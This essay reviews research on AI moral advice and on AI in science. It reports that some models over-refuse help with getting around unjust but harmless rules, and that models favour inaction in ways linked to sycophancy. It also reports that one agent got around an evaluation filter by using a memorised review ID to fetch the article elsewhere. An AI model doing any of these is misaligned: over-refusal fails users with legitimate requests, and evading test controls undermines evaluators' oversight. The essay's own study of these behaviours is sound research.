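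Most tests of AI's moral abilities skip much of the work of noticing what matters. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier tests relied too heavily on ready-made scenarios with the moral features already highlighted, concentrated on verdicts rather than reasoning, and did too little to check whether models recognise when they need more information. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who co-wrote that paper, argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that anyone who has summarised a real choice in under 500 words has already done nearly all the work of noticing what matters.

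A chatbot's user does this work when she types her message. People in Bean and colleagues' study often left out medical facts that the model needed. People may leave out moral details just as often, and they have more reason to omit the ones that make them look bad. If the woman doesn't mention her promise, the chatbot can't weigh it unless it asks the right question.

### Good answers and good reasons

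In 2026, Julia Haas and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities published a paper in *Nature* on how to test AI's moral competence, as distinct from its moral performance. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches, moral performance means producing morally appropriate answers, while moral competence means producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

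A chatbot might advise against lying in every test case only because the text it learned from usually condemns lying. It could perform very well until someone asks how to keep a surprise party secret from his wife. A competent adviser would see why lying, though usually wrong, is harmless here. The paper therefore recommends changing both morally relevant and irrelevant details in test cases. A surprise party should change the advice about lying, but moving the lie from a Monday to a Tuesday shouldn't. The counterfactual tests for bias checked only that irrelevant changes made no difference, so a model that gave everyone the same answer would pass them.

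Haas and her co-authors also want tests to use unfamiliar cases, because models have probably already read the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them. They want each question asked in several formats, because researchers have found that models can give opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they have to pick an option or reply briefly in their own words. Cultures can also differ on what counts as a good answer, and Haas and her co-authors don't think a clever test can solve that problem.

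May doesn't believe current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. A good track record can justify relying on a drug nobody fully understands, but moral advice has no such record because there is often no agreed right answer to compare it with. Personal dilemmas also differ so much in detail that almost every one is partly new. Evidence that a model responds to the right considerations would be one of the few good reasons to expect sound advice in a case nobody has tested.

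### Why people rate the advice highly

People who don't know whether moral advice came from a person or an AI often prefer the AI's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4, and the participants rated GPT-4's higher. The human answers came from university students, which isn't a very demanding comparison. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to GPT-4's writing style.

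Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared AI advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. In an earlier version of the study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*). But Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

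Meincke and his colleagues avoided that problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They also gave the model a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that style would matter less. Their raters included a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. The 11 panel members who directly compared the two pieces of advice chose the AI's 55.5% of the time, which is too close to half to show a preference among so few people. But the experts didn't clearly prefer Appiah's advice either, so the public's high ratings aren't just a sign that laypeople can't judge ethics.

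In the main experiment, 642 members of the public saw some of the same dilemmas. One group chose between a human expert and an AI system before seeing any advice, and chose the AI in 27% of cases. Another group read advice from both, with the sources named, and preferred the AI's in 47% of cases. When the researchers hid the sources, the figure was 54%. The rise from 27% to 47% is hard to interpret because the first group was asked whose advice they wanted and the second was asked which advice was more useful. The 7-point difference between named and hidden sources is a fairer measure of how much lower people rate moral advice because it comes from AI.

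For four of the dilemmas, participants were less keen on the AI after reading its advice. In these cases, Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. One dilemma was about moving someone's unattended belongings on a beach, and a person asking about that may just want an answer.

Even experts thought the advice read well, but high ratings don't show that following it would turn out well. Newspaper dilemmas also come from letters whose writers have already explained most of the situation.

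### Whether the advice changes people's minds

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether people follow moral advice even when it is arbitrary. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one of them, together with a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can save them by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person; in the other, by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

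Participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice after reading an argument for it, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority's verdict. The effect was about the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without any advice. But the judgements they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read, so many of them must have been wrong.

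There is nothing wrong with changing your mind because of a good argument, but here chance decided which argument each person saw, as it would have for someone asking ChatGPT at the time.

The experiment probably exaggerates how easily moral advice sways people. The researchers recruited 1,851 participants but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say what the advice had been and who had given it, and people who read that carefully may be easier to influence. Few people have a settled opinion about trolley problems, whereas the woman with the ageing father may have been thinking about her situation for months. A follow-up study, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), found that ChatGPT's advice had an effect similar to an expert's but didn't influence every decision. Decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant.

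### A bias against doing anything

Moral advice from AI can also be consistently biased. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that LLMs had this bias more strongly than people did. They compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 Americans on dilemmas such as whether to report unethical practices. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but in moral dilemmas they more often recommended doing nothing. The researchers confirmed the bias in two further experiments, one of which used everyday conflicts from Reddit.

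Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", while people did not. Such a model may advise silence if someone asks "Should I tell my friend that her husband is cheating?", but advise telling her if the question is "Should I keep quiet about it?" The user would not know that the advice depended on the wording.

Both biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that Cheung and her co-authors compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without this training and one trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. This evidence comes from only one family of models, but it fits the way ratings can reward sycophancy. Raters may see a cautious "no" as responsible even when the better advice is to act.

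Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test for omission bias, with 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, you and a friend find a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend will put it down only if you say so, and the model is asked whether you should. In the second, the friend will put it down unless you object, and the model is asked whether you should object. If it answers "no" both times, the deer suffers in the first version and dies quickly in the second, so the model seems to favor inaction regardless of the outcome. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

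| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

This design can reveal mistakes even when people disagree about the right answer. If only the outcome matters, a model that gives the same answer to both versions must be wrong once, whether or not the deer should die. Gemma-3-12B did this in about 56% of the pairs, so by that standard at least 28% of its answers were wrong. Gemini-2.0-flash had the least omission bias but was less consistent than two other models, because it often recommended acting in both versions.

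But some philosophers would deny that only the outcome matters. Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, and someone who thinks so could refuse both to order the deer's death and to interfere with a friend's decision to have it killed. It is harder to defend a model that recommends going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled but recommends against scheduling the same operation, when the risks and benefits are identical. Lee and colleagues give this as an example of what omission bias could cause.

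The percentages also overstate how common the problem is. The researchers chose dilemmas that divide schools of moral philosophy. The eight models averaged about 30% omission bias on these, compared with about 17% on a random sample of all the researchers' dilemmas. Inaction always meant answering "no", so some of the effect may be the lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, and models were more consistent when prompted to consider moral principles before answering. None of the eight was among the leading models by late 2026.

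### How newer models do

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that researchers have underestimated language models' moral reasoning. They re-examined *MoReBench* (2025), in which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for marking essays on moral dilemmas. Even strong models' essays met only about 60–75% of those criteria. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the criteria themselves. Across 100 cases, the criteria written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points.

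They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the project's own instructions allowed. After two LLMs rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models' essays rose from 71% to 89%. The increase is less impressive than it sounds because broader criteria are easier to meet, and GPT-5.4, which proposed the rewrites, was also one of the models tested.

A model can also cover most of the relevant points by making a long list, without identifying which ones should decide the case. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small and old model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, which suggests that listing them isn't very hard. Many of the models' extra points were about how to reason, such as presenting both sides fairly and separating facts from assumptions. The philosophers' extra points were more often about what would happen to people's careers, institutions or relationships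 in the particular case. For the woman with the ageing father, a warning that her brother may never forgive her is probably more useful than a reminder to be balanced.

Irrelevant details can affect some models' moral verdicts. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding text or images irrelevant to a moral question shifted models' judgements by 30% or more in some cases. Lazar's group later inserted distractions, including some from that study, into 1,000 cases and found that models still identified mostly the same morally relevant features. The two results are compatible because a model can notice the same features but weigh them differently.

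Lazar concludes that the best models reason well about individual written cases, probably better than the typical person, but he is less satisfied with how coherent their judgements are. His group wrote sets of seven statements, each more worth choosing than the last, and had models compare every statement with the same alternatives. A coherent model should choose the better statements more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, far above the 10% scored by a model without chatbot training, but low for something people ask about right and wrong. Lazar thinks a model's reasons deserve little trust unless its judgements are coherent, because LLMs can easily produce a justification for any side of a question.

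His group also tested whether models can tell when a rule doesn't deserve obedience. They asked for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, where helping would harm nobody, and included other requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. Grok was as undiscriminating in the other direction and helped with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini did better, though they too refused some people they should have helped. An adviser who can't recognise a bad rule will fail the people who most need moral advice about one. (Lazar's research has received funding from OpenAI, among others.)

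### Taking moral beliefs on trust

Some philosophers think people shouldn't take moral beliefs on anyone else's word, even that of a model with flawless moral judgement. Suppose a man believes that eating meat is wrong only because a trusted friend told him so. In 2009, the philosopher Alison Hills argued that such a person lacks moral understanding even if the friend is right. He can't explain why eating meat is wrong or work out what that implies about wearing leather shoes, and if he gives up meat, he isn't acting on the reasons that make it right to do so. Hills doesn't object to advice that helps people see those reasons for themselves.

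In the same year, Sarah McGrath asked why it seems strange to believe that something is wrong purely because somebody said so, when nobody finds it strange to believe a weather forecaster. One difference, she later pointed out, is that we can compare forecasts with the weather but have no similarly independent way to check a person's moral judgement.

Hills's argument shows that deferring to someone else's moral judgement is second best to understanding the reasons oneself, but deference is sometimes good enough. A man who knows he is prejudiced against his daughter's fiancé may treat him more fairly by trusting his wife's opinion than his own. It would be better if he understood why she is right, but the fiancé has good reason to prefer being treated fairly now to waiting until he does.

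Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser in 2018 that largely avoids Hills's objection. The user would supply the moral principles, and the AI would gather the facts and work out what those principles imply. Someone who wanted to eat ethically could say how much she cares about animals, workers and the climate, and the AI would tell her which foods fit those priorities. She would rely on it for facts and consistency, but not for her values. This is close to the value-flexible system that McDougall wanted for medicine. But if the system applied only the user's principles, it would make a selfish person more consistently selfish. It would need moral principles beyond the user's to correct this.

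Someone then has to choose those views. MedEthEx, an early medical ethics program, learned from one ethicist's verdicts on a series of cases. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out, it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its advice only approximated one person's opinions. LLMs learn from far more people, but they can still favour one outlook. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites research suggesting that Delphi, a model trained to make moral judgements, followed liberal Western principles, such as placing personal autonomy above community.

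One way to test whether an objection is really about AI is to ask whether it would still apply if the advice came from a wise friend. Hills's objection would, because the man who gives up meat understands no more if he trusts a friend, a priest or a newspaper columnist than if he trusts ChatGPT. McGrath's doubt about checking also applies to human advisers. Contradictions, like bias, are easier to find in a model than in a person, but a model whose answers never contradict each other could still be consistently wrong.

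Other objections apply specifically to AI. A friend may already know the woman's father and remember her promise, while a chatbot would need to be told about both. A popular chatbot's tendency to favour doing nothing also affects far more people than any one friend's would. A friend's explanation of her advice is at least some evidence of what she cares about, but a chatbot's stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached its verdict.

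That last difference matters much less if the woman judges the reasons for herself. If a chatbot asks whether she ever promised her father anything, and she sees why the answer matters, she doesn't have to trust the chatbot.

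## AI as a source of evidence in science

Scientists publish their data and reasoning so that other people can check their conclusions rather than take them on trust. But nobody can check everything, and researchers now use AI for work they once did themselves or left to colleagues. Advice from doctors and chatbots depends on the results, so a mistake in the research can affect many patients.

| Role of the AI | What goes in | What comes out | How someone could notice an error |
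|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising literature | A question, or the text of a study | A conclusion or summary | Read the studies, or compare with an expert review |
| Simulating research participants | A description of a person and a question | The answer that person might give | Ask real people |
| Judging research | Proposals or papers | A score or preference | Do the research, or ask other experts |
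| Producing results | A problem or a data set | A proof, analysis or finding | Check the proof by computer, or repeat the study |

The checks in the last column take very different amounts of work. Scientists can use an easy check instead of trusting the AI, but they will usually skip one that takes as much work as the AI was supposed to save.

### Drawing conclusions from the literature

Doctors often treat Cochrane reviews as the best available summaries of medical evidence. The reviewers search for every study on a question, judge the quality of each and write a short conclusion. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which can search the web and read pages over many steps, reach the same conclusions. The researchers turned the stated aims of 268 reviews into questions. All the reviews came out after the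 training data of the eight main systems ended, so these systems could not have memorised the answers.

An agent could still find the review online and copy it, so the researchers tested the agents both with ordinary web access and with a filter that hid Cochrane's pages and anything published after the review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model they tested later, got around the filter by using a review's identification number, which it had memorised, to fetch the article from another database. The researchers then blocked this route.

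To score an answer, LLMs split it into single facts and compared them with the review. Suppose an answer contains ten facts, of which the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention three. Its precision is the supported share multiplied by the share that isn't contradicted, or 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the answer also covers half of the facts in the review's conclusion, its recall is 0.5. The final score, F1, is an average of the two that gives more weight to the lower one, in this case 0.52.

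OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best F1 of the eight, at 0.508 with ordinary web access and 0.337 with the filter. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.411 with the filter. The unfiltered score is more relevant to someone whose question Cochrane has already answered, since an agent should find that review. The filtered scores are a better guide to questions that nobody has reviewed, where a user has no expert conclusion to compare the answer with.

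Jung and colleagues also tested three tools that the public or doctors already use, without the filter.

| Tool | F1 | Answers that contradicted the review at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 59% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| OpenEvidence, made for clinicians | 0.522 | 50.8% |

These figures make the answers look worse than they are. A true statement lowers an answer's precision if the review doesn't mention it, and a single contradiction puts a long answer in the last column. If each answer contained 20 facts and each fact had a 4% chance of contradicting the review, 56% of answers would contain at least one contradiction. No second team of experts took the test for comparison. The review's own conclusion scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted it as an answer, but other experts would have chosen and worded their points differently. Two doctors who labelled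 the same facts for precision agreed on only 69% of them.

Agents often got the direction of a treatment's effect backwards or misjudged how good the evidence was. The researchers read 20 records of agents at work. In 18 of them, the agent made mistakes in putting the evidence together, such as reporting an effect size that appeared in no source. Agents had trouble finding or choosing sources in only six.

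### Finding the studies

Ordinary chatbots also miss many studies. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots for the original studies on the questions covered by 20 new Cochrane reviews. They asked each question four times as a patient, four times as a clinician and four times as a researcher, which gave 720 answers. On average, an answer listed 39.2% of the studies the Cochrane reviewers included.

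ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, found 63.1% of the studies included in the reviews, Claude Sonnet 5 found 37.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17.3%. Gemini's figure was low partly because it listed only about four studies, while the reviews included 22 on average. All 720 answers combined found 74.2% of the studies.

Users who said they were researchers got slightly more of the included studies (42.8%) than users who said they were patients (36.1%), although the rest of the request was the same.

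The chatbots also favoured large trials. Each doubling in the number of participants raised the odds that a study would appear in at least one answer by 50%. If a trial with 100 participants had an even chance of appearing, an otherwise similar trial with 200 would have a 60% chance. Large trials are generally more informative, so someone who wants the gist may lose little. But Cochrane's reviewers consider small trials worth including, and a reader who assumes the chatbot's list is complete won't know that the omitted ones exist.

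### Broader claims than the study made

A model can also summarize a source inaccurately when it has the full text. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries broadened findings by dropping the numbers or groups they applied to, changing the past tense to the present, or turning them into recommendations. For example, "The drug reduced pain in 60% of these patients" might become "the drug reduces pain" or "doctors should prescribe the drug".

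Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The models' summaries of the same abstracts usually contained more such conclusions.

| Model | Broad conclusions per 100 summaries, plain request | When told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

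Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full clinical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

A broad conclusion can be justified. If a drug has worked in many trials, it is fair to say "the drug reduces pain". The researchers measured only whether each summary went further than its source, not whether the evidence justified the claim. The models they tested are now old, though the newer models in the test generally did worse than the older ones.

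Errors like this are easy to miss because the summary reads better without the qualifications. Peters said in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* that a generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until you realise that it has changed the meaning. Scientists also make such generalisations. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and warn that different audiences may interpret such sentences differently. A reader can catch the error by opening the original study, which takes a few minutes, but doing this for fifty summaries would defeat the purpose of using them.

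### Simulated participants

Psychologists and market researchers would save a lot of money if a model could answer their questionnaires in place of people. Bean and colleagues' study gives one reason for caution, since their simulated patients chose the right care more often than real participants did. But those simulations had no information about any particular person.

In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested the idea under more favourable conditions. They built a "digital twin" of each person by giving an LLM that person's answers to a long series of earlier questions. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins and compared the answers on 164 outcomes. The twins matched their humans with about 75% accuracy, but simulations given only a person's basic demographic details did about as well. The correlation between people's answers and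 their twins' was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Accuracy can be high and correlation low because people agree about many things. If 75% of people answer "yes" to a question, a program that always answers "yes" will be right 75% of the time without identifying anyone who answers "no". The extra information about each person improved the correlation, so the twins captured a little of what distinguishes individuals. The twins' answers also varied less than people's.

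A simulation can also make a wrong answer look precise. Suppose half the public supports a policy. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people will usually land within about 3 percentage points of the truth. A million simulated answers would have a random error of only about 0.1 points, but if the model overstates support by 5 points, the result will be close to 55%. Only answers from real participants can reveal that bias. Simulations may still be useful for finding confusing questions before a survey begins, because the survey then tests those findings on real people.

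### Judging which research is worth doing

Scientists also rely on one another to decide which ideas deserve time and money. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do this for AI safety research, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems. A model wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

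The team kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and only scores that researchers gave with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels just 77% of the time, even on these fairly clear cases. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the model's true rate could be about 10 points higher or lower. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

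Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so a model that matches the experts may still be wrong. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also thought that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test still shows that a model's verdict is a poor substitute for an experienced researcher's, however reliable the experts' verdicts are.

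A model can also be far too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) measures whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, partly by comparing their verdicts with experts'. With a standard prompt, LLaMA 3.3 70B, an older model, passed every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. Its scores imply that about three-quarters of the proposals were unsound, so a program that rejected everything would have been right more than twice as often. With a more aggressive prompt, the model caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. As with triage, a model's strictness depends partly on its instructions, and a researcher who sees only the verdict can't tell how strict the model was.

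Models do much better at some parts of research than at others. For *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders who didn't know which was which compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder. They usually preferred the study designs of models released in 2026 to Snyder's, whereas GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time. The models' questions mostly lost to Snyder's, but the human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were valuable, so the test may be weak evidence of who asks better ones. A proposal also has an advantage over a real paper, because its author hasn't yet found out that the data are missing or the natural experiment doesn't work.

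*TasteVal* (2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research where they could learn from their mistakes. The model chose an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model received the result before choosing the next. Claude Opus 5.5 chose better experiments than human experts did. Feedback may explain part of the contrast with *TASTE*, where a model that preferred a bad proposal got no correction, but the tasks also differ in many other ways.

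### When a computer can check the answer

In mathematics, an AI's result can be checked completely. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read.

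The proof could be checked without anyone reading it because it was written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Each step has to follow from earlier ones under fixed rules, and a fairly small program confirms that it does. The result is the same whether a famous mathematician, a student or an AI wrote the proof. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026).

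People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, since a proof of the wrong statement would be useless, and that the proof makes no extra assumptions. They also rely on the people who wrote the checking program. But the statement is short, the program's rules are public, and many mathematicians can examine both. They can do all of this without judging how reliable Claude is.

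In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. A mathematician would have to read the other roughly 400 or take them on trust. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. That small count excludes any errors that took longer than a day to find.

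The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on fewer than one in ten. This low success rate hardly matters when there is a reliable checker. Failed proofs use some computing time and are discarded, and the proofs that pass are as certain as if the model had never failed.

### Why medicine has no such checker

A proof is correct if each step follows from the last, so a reader can check it from the text alone. Establishing that a drug prevents strokes requires giving it to patients and waiting to see whether they have fewer strokes than they otherwise would.

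Computers can check parts of a medical or social study by rerunning the calculations, confirming that a cited paper exists and spotting impossible numbers. Rerunning an analysis would expose an arithmetic error, but it wouldn't reveal that half the patients had stopped taking their tablets, or that the people who answered a survey were unlike those who didn't.

Trying thousands of ideas and keeping the successes works much less well in medicine than in mathematics, because even a good trial can give the wrong result by chance. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 treatments, of which 10 work. In trials, 8 of those 10 pass, but so do 5% of the 90 that don't work, which is 4 or 5 treatments. About 36% of the treatments that pass are then useless. If the system instead proposes 1,000 treatments and still only 10 work, trials with the same error rates pass 8 good ones and about 50 useless ones,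 so about 86% of those that pass are useless. Repeating the successful trials would remove most of the mistakes, but each repetition costs money and exposes more patients to treatments that may not help.

Social science has further problems because people's behaviour changes over time and differs between countries, so a result can be right in one study and not hold in the next even if nobody made a mistake. Researchers also have to decide what to measure, and they may disagree about that for the same reasons Hall and Myers's graders disagreed about which questions were valuable.

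### Trust between scientists

Scientists depend on the honesty and care of colleagues whose work they can't fully check. Koskinen argues that AI disrupts this arrangement. On the view she defends, trusting a colleague is more than relying on them. If a thing you rely on fails, you can only be disappointed, but a colleague who fakes data has betrayed you and has to answer for it.

A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the people who built it, because they understand it, just as a person crossing a bridge trusts its engineers. But nobody, including the developers, fully understands how a system trained on huge amounts of data reaches a particular result. Nobody can therefore take full, informed responsibility for that result, and scientists who use it are relying on the machine rather than on a person who understands it. Koskinen describes a small printed patch that looks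 like a jumble of colours to people but makes image-recognition systems classify almost any scene as a toaster. A scientist would notice that mistake but might miss a subtler one.

One reply, from Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, is that scientists may rely on an opaque system if testing shows that it consistently gets things right. Koskinen accepts that this describes what scientists do, but it still leaves them depending on something that can't answer for its mistakes. (This is close to the worry behind the testimony gap.)

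Another reply treats the scientist and the AI as a single extended thinker. On this view, we can trust a scientist who uses an AI we don't understand, just as we trust people who use their memories without understanding how memory works. Koskinen answers that science doesn't accept a private mental process as a justification. A historian won't accept a recollection without question, and a chemist who dreams up a structure still has to produce evidence that others can examine. With an opaque AI system, there may be no evidence apart from the output.

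Her argument doesn't apply when scientists use AI only to come up with an idea and then justify it separately, without opaque AI. She agrees with Duede that opacity does no harm in that case. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example, because Claude's route to it was opaque but the proof is public. The answers of simulated participants qualify only if someone also asks real people.

Koskinen's requirement seems too strict for most uses, which fall between these two. A team that tests an image classifier on thousands of known cases can take responsibility for the test, publish the error rates and state how many false alarms it will accept to avoid a miss. This falls short of full responsibility for every output, but scientists also work without full knowledge of one another's thinking. Her argument is more persuasive for literature summaries. When a model drops a qualification, it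 in effect settles whether that detail matters, and no person has made that choice or knows about it.

### Illusions of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that AI tools may give scientists three illusions. Scientists may believe they understand a subject more deeply than they do because an AI tool explains or predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And they may believe AI is objective when it reflects the data and the people that shaped it.

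Their paper makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment, and the evidence for each illusion is different. Overgeneralised summaries could easily produce the first illusion, since a reader who never sees a study's limits will think its lesson is clearer than it is. But Peters and Chin-Yee measured the texts, not what readers believed. Scientists who stop reading original studies might also become worse at judging them, much as doctors might lose clinical skills.

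Not understanding something is different from wrongly believing that you understand it. A mathematician who knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but admitted to having no idea why, would have made no mistake. The danger is greater when a fluent summary makes readers feel that they understand and nothing contradicts that feeling.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some large-scale evidence about the second illusion in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

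Productive scientists may have been more likely to take up AI, so the first two figures don't show what AI would do for anyone else. Much of the AI in these papers was machine learning that predates chatbots. The narrowing is modest, and it could partly reflect where large data sets already existed. Still, it is what one would expect from Messeri and Crockett's argument. Each scientist has good reason to choose a problem that AI handles well, and may not notice that many others have made the same choice.

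## What makes reliance on AI advice safer

Patients usually have to decide whether to follow a chatbot's advice without the kind of check a computer can run on an AI's mathematical proof. Developers, researchers and lawmakers have proposed ways to make relying on AI advice safer. Most studies of these remedies measured what people felt or intended, so much less is known about whether the remedies improved anyone's health.

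### Asking for what is missing

Bean and colleagues found that patients often leave out facts a chatbot needs. A developer can have the chatbot ask for them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people about to see a doctor. The researchers, who work at Google, randomly assigned 5,960 US adults to one of three chatbots in the Google Health app. All three used the same model and differed only in their hidden instructions.

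Two of them, the "visit preparation agents", asked about the visit and the patient's symptoms, explained what was likely to happen, answered questions, suggested topics to raise and then wrote a summary. One gave shorter replies than the other, but they did about equally well, so the researchers combined their results. The control chatbot also kept a summary, but had no instructions on how to prepare someone for a visit.

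| | Control | Visit preparation agents |
|---|---|---|
| Patients felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Clinicians rated every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians rated every step medically safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |

(The difference in safety could easily be due to chance.)

Patients' ratings had no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so a patient's feeling of being well prepared is not good evidence that they are. Two weeks later, only 59 of the people who answered a follow-up survey had seen a clinician, and about 70% in each group had raised the topics they had prepared. The study did not measure whether their doctors made better diagnoses or they recovered sooner.

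The comparison is also weaker than you would expect from a study of 5,960 people. Most of them never started a conversation, and the researchers excluded many conversations that were empty or not about health. They kept 37% of the control chatbot's conversations and 46% of the agents', so the two groups may have been less similar than when they were randomly assigned. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, such as the type of visit. But the study had no group that prepared without AI, so we can't tell from it whether the agents are better than a printed list of questions.

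In a hospital, a chatbot can also interview patients and send a report to their doctor. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Some of them talked to a chatbot, which sent a report to the specialist they were about to see. The patients who used the chatbot found it easier to communicate with the doctor, and their consultations lasted 3.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.4 for those who had not used it. Including the 3.5 minutes they spent with the chatbot, they had more time in total to describe their problem.

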